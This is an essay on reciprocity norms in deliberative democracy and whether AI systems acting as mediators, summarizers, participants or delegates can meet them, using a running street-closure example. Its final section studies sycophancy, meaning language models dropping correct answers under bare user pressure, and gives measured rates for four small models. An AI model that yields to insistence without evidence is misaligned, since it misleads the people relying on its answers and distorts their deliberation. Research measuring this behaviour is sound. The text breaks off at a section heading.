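# Reciprocity norms for AI in public deliberation and mediation

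## Public deliberation and the parts AI plays in it

Deliberative democracy is the view that citizens who make laws for one another owe one another reasons for them. On this view, a public decision gets its authority from the exchange of reasons that precedes it, not from the vote count alone. Deliberation, in this sense, is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons about a shared decision. Since the 1980s, organizers have put the idea into practice by gathering a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people, usually by lottery, and giving them time to study and discuss a public question.

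AI systems have recently taken over parts of the work of public deliberation. They draft statements for a group to agree on, summarize what people said, contribute questions and arguments to discussions, and speak for people who are absent. But theorists of deliberation wrote their rules for people, and those rules are mutual, so anyone who offers an argument must also be ready to hear one. Reciprocity is the general name for these mutual demands. It is unclear which of them an AI system could meet, and the answer depends a good deal on the system's role in the discussion.

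### Giving reasons and counting votes

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its main shopping street to cars. It could hold a vote, in which residents mark yes or no and nobody has to explain their choice. If a shop owner votes no because her suppliers deliver at ten, her vote counts as much as that of a man who votes no because he dislikes the mayor. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (2004) call such methods aggregative. People who use them take preferences as given and look only for a fair or efficient way to combine them. Cost-benefit analysis is also aggregative, but it combines preferences by calculation rather than by vote.

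Gutmann and Thompson define the deliberative alternative as one in which free and equal citizens justify decisions by giving one another reasons that the others can accept and understand. The conclusions bind everyone for now but remain open to challenge. On the shopping street, the owner would have to say that her problem is deliveries. Someone could then propose letting vans in until eleven, which nobody could have offered as an answer if she had only said "no". A traffic engineer could present a technical forecast if she explained its basis in terms the residents could follow and they had some independent reason to trust her. If the council closed the street, opponents could fairly ask it to review the decision in a year.

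Gutmann and Thompson illustrate the difference with a case from Oregon. In the early 1990s a state commission had to decide which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. It ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by costs and benefits, and put capping a tooth far above removing an appendix. After a public outcry the commission sponsored community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new one was better. Once legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they also found more money. But the rationing fell only on poor people, who were largely missing from the process. The legislature also still had to vote, because deliberation doesn't end on its own unless people reach consensus, which they rarely do. Aggregative methods at least produce a definite result by procedures that few people dispute.

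In practice, deliberative bodies discuss an issue before they vote on it. Unlike in a plain vote, participants may change what they want during the process. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, makes this openness part of the definition, requiring participants to be "genuinely open to revising their views in light of better arguments".

### How a citizens' assembly runs

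A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, broadly representative group that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The non-profit institute DemocracyNext reports in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026) that more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and smaller citizens' juries have been held worldwide.

Preparation takes months. According to the institute's handbook chapter *Before the Assembly*, the public authority that wants advice (here, the town council) frames a neutral question and publicly commits to responding to the recommendations. It normally hires a separate organization to run the assembly independently. That organization often mails invitations to 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people and selects, from those who accept, a group whose make-up matches the community's. Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members, while national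 ones in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185. Members should receive a fee and help with childcare, and they should meet for at least four full days.

The companion chapter, DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, describes what happens next. A senior figure from the council welcomes the members and explains the task. The members set their own ground rules and criteria for judging solutions. They then study the evidence, question experts and ask for more speakers where they see gaps. They compare options and weigh trade-offs in small groups, and draft recommendations over several rounds. The council may comment on a draft's clarity, but the members decide the final wording. Members then vote on each recommendation, which needs the support of 75 to 80 percent of them to enter the report.

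Much depends on the facilitators. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which considered the constitution's restrictions on abortion in 2016 and 2017, seated its members at round tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator and a note-taker, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The Citizens' Assembly's *Detailed Conversation Starters* for November 2016 told facilitators to introduce themselves and the note-taker, explain the ground rules, hear from everyone and make sure people shared the speaking time. Each discussion ended with a five-to-ten-minute recap so that the main points reached the table's written summary. Since some members might be too nervous to speak in the public session, the facilitator also noted the table's top three questions and was ready to ask them.

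The Citizens' Assembly's *Detailed Conversation Starters* (2017) for a weekend the following April added two rules. If members asked a facilitator for an opinion, the facilitator was to remind them that giving one was not part of the role. The table also had to agree on any question the facilitator would ask on its behalf. So even an all-human assembly has someone at the table who does not exchange reasons with the others and needs their consent to speak for them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) notes that facilitators must also synthesize views continuously while people talk, and later produce full summaries for members, policymakers and the wider public.

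### How a Deliberative Poll runs

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 conducted since then, in over 50 countries and jurisdictions (*What is Deliberative Polling®?*). Pollsters first survey a random, representative sample. They then invite the respondents to spend a weekend together and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and develop questions, which they put to competing experts and political leaders. At the end, they answer the original survey questions again.

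Outside observers, like moderators, must stay neutral. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide* tells facilitators to make sure that observers don't intervene or reveal their positions through facial expressions or body language.

A citizens' assembly produces a text written by its members, while a Deliberative Poll measures how participants' opinions change. In 2009, residents of Poznań, Poland, deliberated about what to do with a football stadium after the 2012 European Championship. Support for having a private operator commercialize activities inside the stadium, while leaving the surrounding area to the city and to sport and recreation, rose from 28 to 48 percent. Support for having the city pay fell from 27 to 7 percent. The Stanford lab interprets such shifts as the conclusions the whole public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged.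 In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge the political theorist Cristina Lafont's objection that people who never deliberated may disagree with the result and see no reason to feel represented by it.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Lafont's worry points to a limit that Fishkin himself has described as a trilemma. Democrats want political equality, so that every voice counts the same, as well as mass participation and deliberation, in which people think the issue through. Fishkin claims that familiar institutions can deliver any two of these but tend to lose the third. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give an example of each failure, and all three fit the shopping street. A referendum would reach the whole town and count everyone equally, but most voters would give the matter little thought. An open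 online forum might attract plenty of argument from many people but heavily over-represent organized interests and people with free evenings. An assembly of 36 residents, even if well chosen and well run, would leave out almost everyone else.

One obstacle to public deliberation is that a resident who is one voter among thousands has little reason to spend a weekend on traffic counts, a condition political scientists call rational ignorance. Deliberation is also expensive. DemocracyNext puts the cost of an assembly between 47,500 dollars for a small local one in Brazil and several million euros for a large national one in France, and a significant share of that pays members and skilled facilitators. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed "Deliberation Day", on which the whole United States would deliberate in small local groups a few weeks before a national election.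 This would require a great many moderators, and Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford concluded that training even thousands would be too hard, according to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse*.

They built an automated moderator for online video discussions instead. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts silent participants to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It lets the group decide some things by poll, such as whether they have discussed a proposal enough. In 2021 Fishkin and colleagues used the platform for a national Deliberative Poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 groups. Opinion moved significantly on 66 of 72 propositions, and participants rated the platform at least as well as people in other projects had rated human moderators. A control group of 661 people answered the same questionnaires without deliberating.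 This comparison supports crediting the changes to the deliberation as a whole, but it does not show how a human moderator would have done with the same groups and materials.

Newer proposals give AI much more to do than manage the speaking queue. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to prompt people to reflect, to cluster and summarize thousands of contributions, and to moderate. Each extra participant then requires a little more computing time, whereas an assembly would need more staff. They argue that none of this requires the AI to make judgments on anyone's behalf. That seems too optimistic for summaries, because somebody or something has to decide which remarks belong together and which are too rare to mention. They also warn that model-written summaries often under-represent minority views.

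DemocracyNext has a different concern, that deliberation also trains people to listen and reason, and that they lose this training when organizers automate those activities. It sees little harm in automatic transcription or translation. Having AI draft a summary gives participants less practice but may be worth it when time is short. But DemocracyNext thinks that if AI takes over making sense of what people said, the exercise is no longer deliberation.

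### What a language model is

Organizers use language models for drafting and summarizing. These programs produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. In training, the developer runs the program on enormous quantities of writing and automatically adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. At that stage the model only predicts the next word, as Tessler and colleagues note. Developers then train it further for a task, for instance on people's ratings of its output, or steer it with written instructions, or both. Developers therefore decide much of how a system will treat residents before any resident uses it.

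What residents type has a more limited effect. The text of a conversation is part of the model's input and influences later replies, but an ordinary conversation does not change the trained parameters. Even if the shop owner spends an hour on her delivery problem and the system ends up agreeing with her, the next resident starts with the same model she did, unless someone stores her conversation and supplies it as input, or the developer later uses it for training.

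### Four roles on one street

AI's work in deliberation can be divided up in several ways. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists moderation, translation, summarization, help with writing, and facilitation. An AI translator or timekeeper can be unfair, for example by serving one language better than another, but questions of reciprocity are sharpest in the four roles where a system produces words that count as somebody's reasons or position.

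An **AI mediator** drafts or revises a statement meant to win a group's agreement. Each of the 36 assembly members types a paragraph about the street. The system then drafts a statement proposing to close the street from eleven to six, with two parking bays for disabled drivers and a review after a year. The members criticize the draft, and the system revises it. If they adopt the result as their shared position, it becomes their group statement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which works in a similar way.

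An **AI summarizer** is asked to report what participants said, not to produce agreement. If 1,400 residents send comments to the council, for example, the summarizer might report that deliveries are the most common complaint, that opinion on the closure splits almost evenly, and that eleven people from one housing block fear delays to ambulances. It would fail at its task if it made the town sound united, whereas a mediator is expected to reduce the division.

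An **AI participant** contributes arguments, questions or suggestions in its own turn. For example, if three people at a table have praised the quiet that a street closure would bring, the system might ask how somebody who cannot walk far would reach the pharmacy. It might also argue for one side. A platform in Washington, DC, comes close to this role. Its AI agent prompts users to reflect and generates follow-up questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. The platform also drafts consensus statements, so one product can fill two roles in a single session.

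An **AI delegate** deliberates on behalf of a particular person who is absent. Mediators save organizers' time, but *Habermolt* (2026), which presents a system of delegates, observes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A nurse who works nights cannot do this, so she spends ten minutes telling a delegate what she thinks about the street, and it takes her place in the discussion. When another resident makes an argument she has never heard, the delegate has to respond as her representative while she is asleep.

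In its introduction to *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, an interview with Fishkin (2025), the magazine Jacobin describes deliberation as meeting as moral equals, exchanging reasons, considering evidence and staying open to a change of mind. The shop owner and the nurse owe these duties to each other. When an AI is involved, it is unclear what it owes citizens in each of its roles and what they owe it.

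## What reciprocity means in deliberative theory

Writers on deliberation use "reciprocity" for at least three demands, often without separating them. Mutual justification requires each side to offer reasons the other could accept. Openness to persuasion requires each side to be ready to change its view when it hears good reasons. Equal standing requires each side to recognize the other as an equal who is owed reasons and must answer for their own.

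People who meet one of these three demands usually meet the others, but not always. The shop owner could explain her delivery problem in terms that any resident could accept and still have no intention of changing her vote. A resident with no settled opinion might weigh every argument and never offer one. A council officer might answer each letter about the street, and even amend the plan when a letter is good, while seeing the letters only as information from people to whom he owes nothing. An AI system could plausibly meet one of these demands and fail another, so it matters which of them the theorists require.

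### Reasons the other side could accept

Gutmann and Thompson (2002), in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, tie the duty to give reasons to the laws that citizens collectively impose on one another. If a town votes to close a street, the closure will bind a shop owner whether or not she agrees, so those who vote for it owe her a reason. According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, that reason should appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. "Because most of us want it" is not an adequate reason, since it only names a procedure, and "Because it is good for the town" is not adequate by itself.

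Gutmann and Thompson use the word "reciprocity" for the other half of their definition, that people can understand the reasons others give them. They also require people to argue in public, not just in their own heads, and not to rest a case on revelation alone. They think a government may in principle rely on secret evidence if it has good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. The US government relied partly on secret intelligence before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. People did later challenge that intelligence, and the government's reasons did not hold up.

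The American philosopher John Rawls has his own criterion of reciprocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, people meet it when they are willing to propose and abide by fair principles of cooperation that others can accept, provided the others are willing too. Because of this condition, the criterion describes a relationship between people who are each prepared to bind themselves, and it isn't obvious what a citizen would owe under it to a party that cannot bind itself to anything.

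Rawls also applies the duty to fewer questions. It covers what he calls constitutional essentials, such as who may vote and which liberties everyone has, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On everything else, citizens may vote according to their religious or philosophical convictions without offering public reasons. The street closure would probably fall outside the duty, unless it cut disabled residents off badly enough to raise a question of basic rights. Critics have roughly this kind of exception in mind when they doubt that Rawls can draw the line at all, because almost anything a government does affects somebody's rights or resources at least indirectly.

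Rawls and other philosophers of public reason ask what people could accept, usually under somewhat idealized conditions, rather than what they have agreed to. In principle, one careful person could run this test alone. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who helped revive the idea of deliberation, thought it was a mistake to test moral rules alone. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) uses the example of Immanuel Kant, who told each person to ask whether they could will a rule for everybody. Habermas replies that one person can answer for everybody only if everybody lives in more or less the same way. In a society with many ways of life, he argues, people have to test the rule together, each from their own understanding of themselves and the world.

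Habermas states the result as two principles. The discourse principle, D, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical argument. The principle of universalization, U, adds that they must be able to accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if everyone followed the norm. He wrote D and U for moral norms, which are weightier than a traffic order, but the street example shows how demanding U is. The residents would have to consider how the closure affects the owner's deliveries, the man who cannot walk far and the people in the housing block who worry about ambulances, and all of them, including these people, would have to be able to accept those effects.

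People must also say yes because the reasons convince them. Habermas calls this an agreement and distinguishes it from a contract, which each person accepts because it serves their own ends. The cyclists make a contract if they let vans in until eleven just to get the owner's vote, but they reach an agreement if they do it because they now see that a street of empty shops is no use to anyone. The wording of the compromise could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from a group statement alone which one the group had reached.

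### Readiness to change one's mind

Habermas builds openness to persuasion into his account of speech. He holds that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims, usually implicitly: that what they say is true, that it is right by norms the hearer can recognize, and that they mean it. A hearer may challenge any of these "validity claims", and the speaker must be prepared to defend them. When the owner says the street has to stay open in the morning because her suppliers come at ten, a neighbor can doubt that they come at ten. He can accept that they do but deny that her convenience gives her any claim on the town. Or he can suspect that her real motive is dislike of the mayor.

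The philosopher Joseph Heath notes in *What is a Validity Claim?* (1998) that Habermas never precisely defined "validity claim". Habermas said only that truth is one and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. The analogy looks weakest for sincerity. The owner can prove that the vans come at ten by showing a delivery note, but her neighbors have to judge her sincerity from her later behavior, for instance from whether she drops her objection once the council has solved the delivery problem.

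Her sincerity matters because Habermas separates communicative action from strategic action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* finds an early version of the contrast in his critique of government by experts, where he distinguished choosing efficient means to an end from interaction between people. Someone acts strategically when they treat what others think as another thing to control. If the owner picks whichever arguments will win the most votes, she is acting strategically even if everything she says is true. In communicative action, her own position would be open to challenge too, because only the "unforced force of the better argument" should decide whether participants say yes or no. Habermas also wants participants to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, so the owner might have to stop thinking of the cyclists as people with too much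 free time.

Gutmann and Thompson ask for less. They write that citizens who deliberate acknowledge that their preferences may change, but the two theorists expect that on many questions this won't happen, however respectfully people argue. They also aren't very particular about motives. In the debate over Iraq, both sides deeply suspected each other of partisanship, but Gutmann and Thompson think it matters more that both acted as if they had an obligation to justify themselves.

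Instead, they put much of the openness into the decision, which is provisional. They keep it open to challenge because people make mistakes and because those who lose a vote accept the result more readily if they have a real chance to reverse it. They also treat their own principles as morally and politically provisional. Some results are more settled than others. Nobody has to reargue slavery in every generation, because the case against it has survived challenge and would survive it again.

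So an institution can be open to persuasion even when few of the people in it are. If the council has to review the closure after a year and hear objections, a good argument can still change the outcome, however the councillors privately feel about hearing it. Habermas would not accept this institutional openness as a full substitute, since he thinks the participants themselves must accept or reject claims according to the better argument. Rawls's criterion has little bearing on the question because it concerns the terms people are willing to propose and live by, and a citizen could satisfy it for decades without changing her mind about much.

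### Someone to whom one owes reasons

The theorists agree more closely on equal standing. Gutmann and Thompson want people to be treated as agents who take part in governing themselves, not as passive subjects of rule. In the Oregon health case, they argue, the commission both improved its list and showed residents respect by consulting them. It would not have shown that respect if it had drawn up an equally good list by itself. But they think respect also depends on results, because a process that regularly produced bad decisions would express little respect for anyone.

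The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives perhaps the clearest account of what makes the relationship mutual. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, people claim the standing to make moral demands of others and, under the right conditions, acknowledge that others have the standing to make demands of them. Equal standing therefore means both that a person can expect reasons from others and that others can hold that person to account. In practice, someone can have the first without the second. For example, parents may owe a small child an explanation, but nobody holds the child responsible for the household budget.

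Habermas expresses the same idea by saying that citizens should be able to see themselves as having authored the norms they have to obey. He adds that each individual's yes or no is "nonsubstitutable", which is a problem for anyone who plans to send a delegate. He also extends deliberation, in principle, to every subject capable of speech and action who can make a relevant contribution. He drew the boundary this widely with excluded people in mind, and whether a machine could count as a "subject" in this sense is a separate question.

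Equal standing is a different kind of demand from the other two. Participants offer acceptable reasons and change their minds during the discussion, and observers can look for both in a transcript. Equal standing depends on the participants' relationship to each other before and after the discussion, so the shop owner's standing doesn't change with how well she argues.

### Young's objection to swapping places

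Habermas wants each participant to adopt the perspective of all the others. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young denied that people can do this, and her alternative takes its name from *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (Young, 1997). *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (La Caze, 2020) summarizes her view that nobody can understand another person's experience by imagining themselves in that person's place, because life histories and social positions differ too much. What remains of reciprocity is the moral respect people owe each other even though they can't trade standpoints.

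A healthy councillor who tries to imagine walking to the pharmacy with a bad hip will picture himself with a sore hip. He won't imagine the habits of a woman who has planned her errands around benches for twelve years. On Young's view, he should ask her and expect her answer to surprise him.

This objection applies less to Habermas than it first seems to. He also thinks imagination is not enough, and he criticizes Kant on those grounds. Both he and Young would want the woman to be present. But Habermas hopes the participants can then work their way to a standpoint from which everyone's interests count equally, whereas Young expects their differences of position to remain and wants people to use them.

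One worry about Young's view is that it could end conversation. The political theorist Jean Elshtain feared that once people define themselves by group differences, each side can say that the other cannot "get it" by definition. Young answers in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that people in different social positions can tell each other what they know, even if they couldn't have imagined it. This corrects the bias of whichever group usually defines the problem and gives everyone a better idea of what a policy is likely to do. She also denies that a group has an essence that outsiders cannot grasp, and holds that groups are made up of people's relations to one another.

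Other philosophers have accepted part of Young's account. La Caze sees problems in Young's use of wonder and gifts to describe the asymmetry, and argues that self-respect complicates it. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency*, an essay on Young and the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, concludes that recognizing another person as a full moral agent requires both symmetry and asymmetry.

If Young is right, the fact that an AI system can never see things from a citizen's point of view is not enough to exclude it from reciprocity. She argues that citizens can't fully do this for each other either, yet they still owe each other respect. But her argument concerns people who each have a life history and a social position of their own, so it gives no reason to think that a party with neither belongs in the relationship.

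Young's second complaint is about what counts as a reason. According to Scudder (2015), she and the political scientist Lynn Sanders argue that a forum that admits only rational argument favors people who already have power, including white men, and excludes people who speak with emotion or use rhetoric. Some historical evidence supports them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all the participants in the coffee houses and salons where Habermas found the beginnings of modern public debate were educated men with property, as he later acknowledged, even though in theory people set rank aside and any literate person could join in.

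Young wanted forums to welcome greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Suppose a resident of the housing block describes the night she waited nineteen minutes for an ambulance. As an argument about closing the street, her story is only one case, and the street was open at the time. Yet she knows something about living there that a traffic count can't measure. Storytelling widens what people may bring to mutual justification but doesn't remove the need for it, because listeners still have to ask whether her story is typical and what it implies for everyone else. The complaint itself depends on equal standing, because it is about whose words the others bother to take up.

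### People whom forums excuse

Some people in human forums already don't have to be open to persuasion, at least about the matter being discussed. A test from Gutmann and Thompson helps explain why. They allow bargaining, voting and even secret executive decisions in a deliberative democracy, provided that someone justifies using these methods at some point in a deliberative process. The test also applies to roles, so a forum may excuse someone from an ordinary duty if it can explain to the participants why doing so serves them.

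Suppose the council closes the street and the shop owner challenges the decision in court. Her lawyer has to give reasons that the judge could accept, so she meets the demand for mutual justification, often better than anyone else in court. But she is not open to persuasion. If the council's lawyer convinces her, she may advise her client to settle, but she won't argue for the council. She isn't sincere in Habermas's sense either, because she presents her client's case and not her own opinion. Courts accept this because everyone knows her role, the other side can have a lawyer too, and the judge, who has to be persuadable, makes the decision. She also may not knowingly mislead the court. Without these conditions, her conduct would not be excusable. If she argued the owner's case at an assembly while posing as an ordinary resident, the other members would have every right to feel cheated.

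An expert witness gets a smaller exemption. The traffic engineer ought to be very open to persuasion about her forecast, and she should correct it if a resident spots that she counted cars during a school holiday. She doesn't have to weigh whether the street should close, because that isn't her decision. Her exemption depends on her keeping to her subject and on the public having grounds to trust her. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* suggests that these grounds might be a record of reliable judgments or an arrangement in which other experts have reason to check her work.

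A neutral chair, like the facilitators at Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, officially has no view to change. She still owes reasons for her own rulings. If she cuts a speaker off, he may ask why, and she should reconsider if he has a point. She is exempt from reciprocity only on the substance of the debate, and only if she stays out of it and the members can object.

Staying neutral is hard because people can steer a discussion without stating an opinion. In *Habermas, AI, and more*, the dispute-resolution scholar Andrew Mamo asks how well his field handles the distinction between communicative and strategic action. He observes that writers on mediation present empathy and listening both as preconditions of mutual understanding and as techniques for satisfying interests efficiently. A mediator who listens warmly because it produces settlements is acting strategically, even if she is neutral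 about the terms. The exemption also weakens when a chair drafts the group's statement, because her choice of words affects the substance. If a member thinks the draft leans one way, she can no longer answer by saying she has no opinion.

In the last case, a resident believes on religious grounds that the town must not hold a Sunday market on the closed street. He listens to the stallholders, can repeat their case in words they would accept, thinks it over and does not change his mind. He has no special role and is a full participant with a vote, so nobody can say the decision belongs to someone else.

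Gutmann and Thompson's theory can accommodate a believer who opposes a street market on religious grounds. They recognize that some conflicts, which they call deliberative disagreements, are between views that people cannot reasonably reject. He owes it to his opponents to consider their position on its merits, rather than blame it on bad motives or faulty judgment, and to look for a justification that minimizes the disagreement. He might, for example, accept a market on Saturdays. They even think that someone who has fairly tested his view against other people's has the most defensible ground for refusing to compromise. Rawls would probably let him vote on his faith here, since a street market is not a constitutional essential. Habermas is stricter and would want to know whether any argument could have changed the man's answer. His opponents may find it hard to tell whether he has honestly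 reconsidered his view or only waited politely for them to finish.

The exemptions for the lawyer, the engineer and the chair depend on arrangements around them: people know the role, it carries limited power, and someone else who is open to persuasion makes the decision. This seems encouraging for anyone who wants to give an AI system a similar role, because a forum can make arrangements for a machine too. But none of the three is exempt because she can't change her mind. The lawyer can be persuaded outside court, though her profession asks her to set that aside when she argues a case. Human forums have never had to settle whether such arrangements would be enough for a participant without the ability to change its mind. The exemptions also cover only openness to persuasion. All three people remain answerable, which is the other half of equal standing. A court can sanction the lawyer, other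 engineers can discredit the forecast, and the assembly's organizers can replace the chair.

### Measuring the ideal

Researchers have built several instruments to assess how closely real discussions match these ideals, and the instruments measure different senses of reciprocity.

The Discourse Quality Index comes closest to measuring mutual justification. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published it in 2003, drawing on Habermas, and first tried it on parliamentary debate. Coders read a transcript and score each speech that makes a demand. They record whether anyone interrupted the speaker and how well the speaker justified the demand. A bare "don't close it" gets the lowest score for justification. "Don't close it before eleven, because my suppliers come at ten and I can't open without stock" scores higher, since it links the reason to the demand, and a speaker who gives two complete justifications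 scores higher still. Coders also note whether the speaker appeals to a group's interest or to the common good, how respectfully they treat other groups, demands and counterarguments, and whether they propose a compromise.

The scores for respect and interruption partly measure equal standing, at least as it shows in behavior. The index barely measures openness to persuasion, apart from giving credit for proposing a compromise. It has no score for sincerity, because coders would have to guess what speakers privately think, so the owner's lawyer could score very well. The resident with the ambulance story might score poorly if she never said "because". Later versions added a code for storytelling, which partly answers Young's complaint.

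With the Deliberative Reason Index, which Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed, researchers don't look at speech at all. Each participant fills in a questionnaire, usually before and after deliberating. They rate a set of statements about the issue, such as "deliveries matter more than quiet", and rank the policy options. For every pair of participants the researchers then calculate two correlations. One, *r*, measures how far the pair agree about the statements, and the other, *q*, how far they agree about the options. The pair are consistent if the two numbers match. On a graph of *q* against *r*, consistent pairs lie on the diagonal, and any other pair lies at a distance from it of

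|*r* − *q*| / √2.

The smaller these distances are across the group, the higher the index. If the shop owner and the florist next door agree strongly on both counts, with *r* and *q* at 0.8, their distance is zero. Two residents who share the same concerns (*r* = 0.8) but rank the options in somewhat opposite orders (*q* = −0.2) are about 0.71 away from the diagonal, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected the concerns to the choice, or that something they haven't mentioned is affecting their rankings. The owner and a cyclist who disagree equally about both, at −0.6 and −0.6, also have a distance of zero, so their disagreement doesn't lower the index.

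A rising score therefore suggests that the group has come to share an understanding of which considerations support which options. Successful mutual justification should produce that understanding, although the index can't show that an exchange of reasons did so. A rising score is weaker evidence of openness to persuasion, because somebody's answers must have changed, but good reasons may not have changed them. The index doesn't measure equal standing. It can be calculated for anything that can fill in the questionnaire, and researchers have applied it to language models.

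Survey researchers treat reciprocity as an attitude. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, define democratic reciprocity as willingness to grant political opponents the same right to express and advocate their views that one hopes to receive from them. They measured it with an index of four questions. One was how far people agreed with the statement "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation." Another was whether it is important to understand such people by imagining how things look from their perspective, an exercise that Young thought could not succeed. These questions concern opponents in general, while a separate set of five measured whether respondents had felt heard by the particular person they had just talked to.

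This scale measures one part of equal standing, the willingness to recognize that opponents are entitled to speak. Argyle and colleagues say that reciprocity in its strongest form also includes being open to persuasion or compromise, but the two statements above don't measure this. In their experiment, reciprocity rose without any systematic shift in people's views on guns. The believer who won't accept a Sunday market could get the highest score, and so could someone who has never given an opponent a reason.

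## Whether a language model can be open to persuasion

A language model often changes its answer when someone argues with it, but that alone is weak evidence that it is open to persuasion. To count as open, it must change its view in response to good reasons but not mere pressure, such as insistence or annoyance, and the change must last wherever the reason for it still applies. Suppose an AI participant at the assembly has said that closing the street would cut accidents. If the traffic engineer supplies a sound study in which a similar closure made no difference, the system's answer should shift a good deal. If a resident only types "Are you sure?", it should hardly shift at all. And if the study was good enough to change the answer at one table, the system shouldn't give the old answer at the next.

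How long a change lasts depends on where the system stores it. It may affect only the current conversation. It may also affect later ones if the product saves notes and gives them back to the model, or every conversation if the developer changes the trained parameters.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move toward a user's view further than the evidence or argument warrants. Rational updating means changing an answer as much as new evidence or a new argument justifies. Either can end with the model agreeing with someone who had disagreed with it, so an observer can't tell which has happened from the reply alone and also needs to know how strong the objection was.

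### How far an answer should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts a number on this. It works with odds and with a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were false than if it were true:

odds after = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio against the claim.

Suppose the model gives an 80% probability that closing the street cuts accidents, which is odds of 4 to 1. A resident objects without giving a reason. People object to false claims somewhat more often than to true ones, perhaps 1.2 times as often, so her objection is weak evidence. Dividing 4 by 1.2 leaves odds of about 3.3 to 1, or 77%. If an engineer instead presents a study whose results are six times as likely if the closure doesn't cut accidents, the odds fall to 0.67 to 1, or 40%, and the model should say that the closure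 probably won't cut accidents.

The same arithmetic shows how large a mistake is. A model that dropped from 80% to 50% after the bare objection would have treated the objection as evidence with a ratio of 4, and one that stayed at 80% after the study would have given the study no weight. If the resident makes the same objection five times, the last four add almost no evidence, but a model that counted each one as new evidence would fall from 80% to about 62%.

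*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that Atwell and colleagues measured sycophancy this way, as a departure from Bayesian updating, and found that models move too far toward users' beliefs. In real conversations, however, the model isn't given a likelihood ratio. If the resident has watched the junction from her window for twenty years, her unexplained "that's wrong" may deserve a ratio above 1.2. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore uses Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change, without assuming that models follow it. It also judges a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new belief turns out to be true, because an unsupported remark may happen to be true and good evidence may point the wrong way.

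### A bare objection against new evidence

Researchers can avoid estimating likelihood ratios by comparing two clear cases. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this with a two-turn test in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. The model first answers a question that has a known correct answer. If it answers correctly, the researchers test for sycophancy by having the user say "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" If it answers incorrectly, they test for rational updating by supplying a reference note with evidence for the correct answer.

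The test measures how often the model drops a correct answer under pressure and how often it corrects a wrong one after seeing evidence. Both rates are necessary because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first while correcting none of its mistakes.

Ma and colleagues ran the test on four small models whose parameters anyone can download. The questions covered common misconceptions, facts about obscure subjects, fact-checking and algebra problems. In another condition, they presented the reference note's content as the user's own opinion. The table gives averages over the four sets of questions.

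| Model | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the note came as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models responded to an unsupported "I think" more often than to relevant evidence, though the two rates come from different questions. Qwen3 was much harder to sway, but it still dropped 36% of its correct answers in fact-checking, compared with 4% in algebra. The last column shows that all four models made less use of a note when it was presented as a person's own view. This matters for public forums because residents usually present evidence that way.

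The test has two limitations. First, it records only whether the answer flips. In the street example, a study with a ratio of 3 should bring the model from 80% down to 57%, but the test would count this large change as no updating because the answer would still be "yes". Second, the evidence in the test always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted any official-looking note would do very well. Such a model would be a poor participant in an assembly where the notes come from rival campaigns.

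### The speaker, the distance and the headcount

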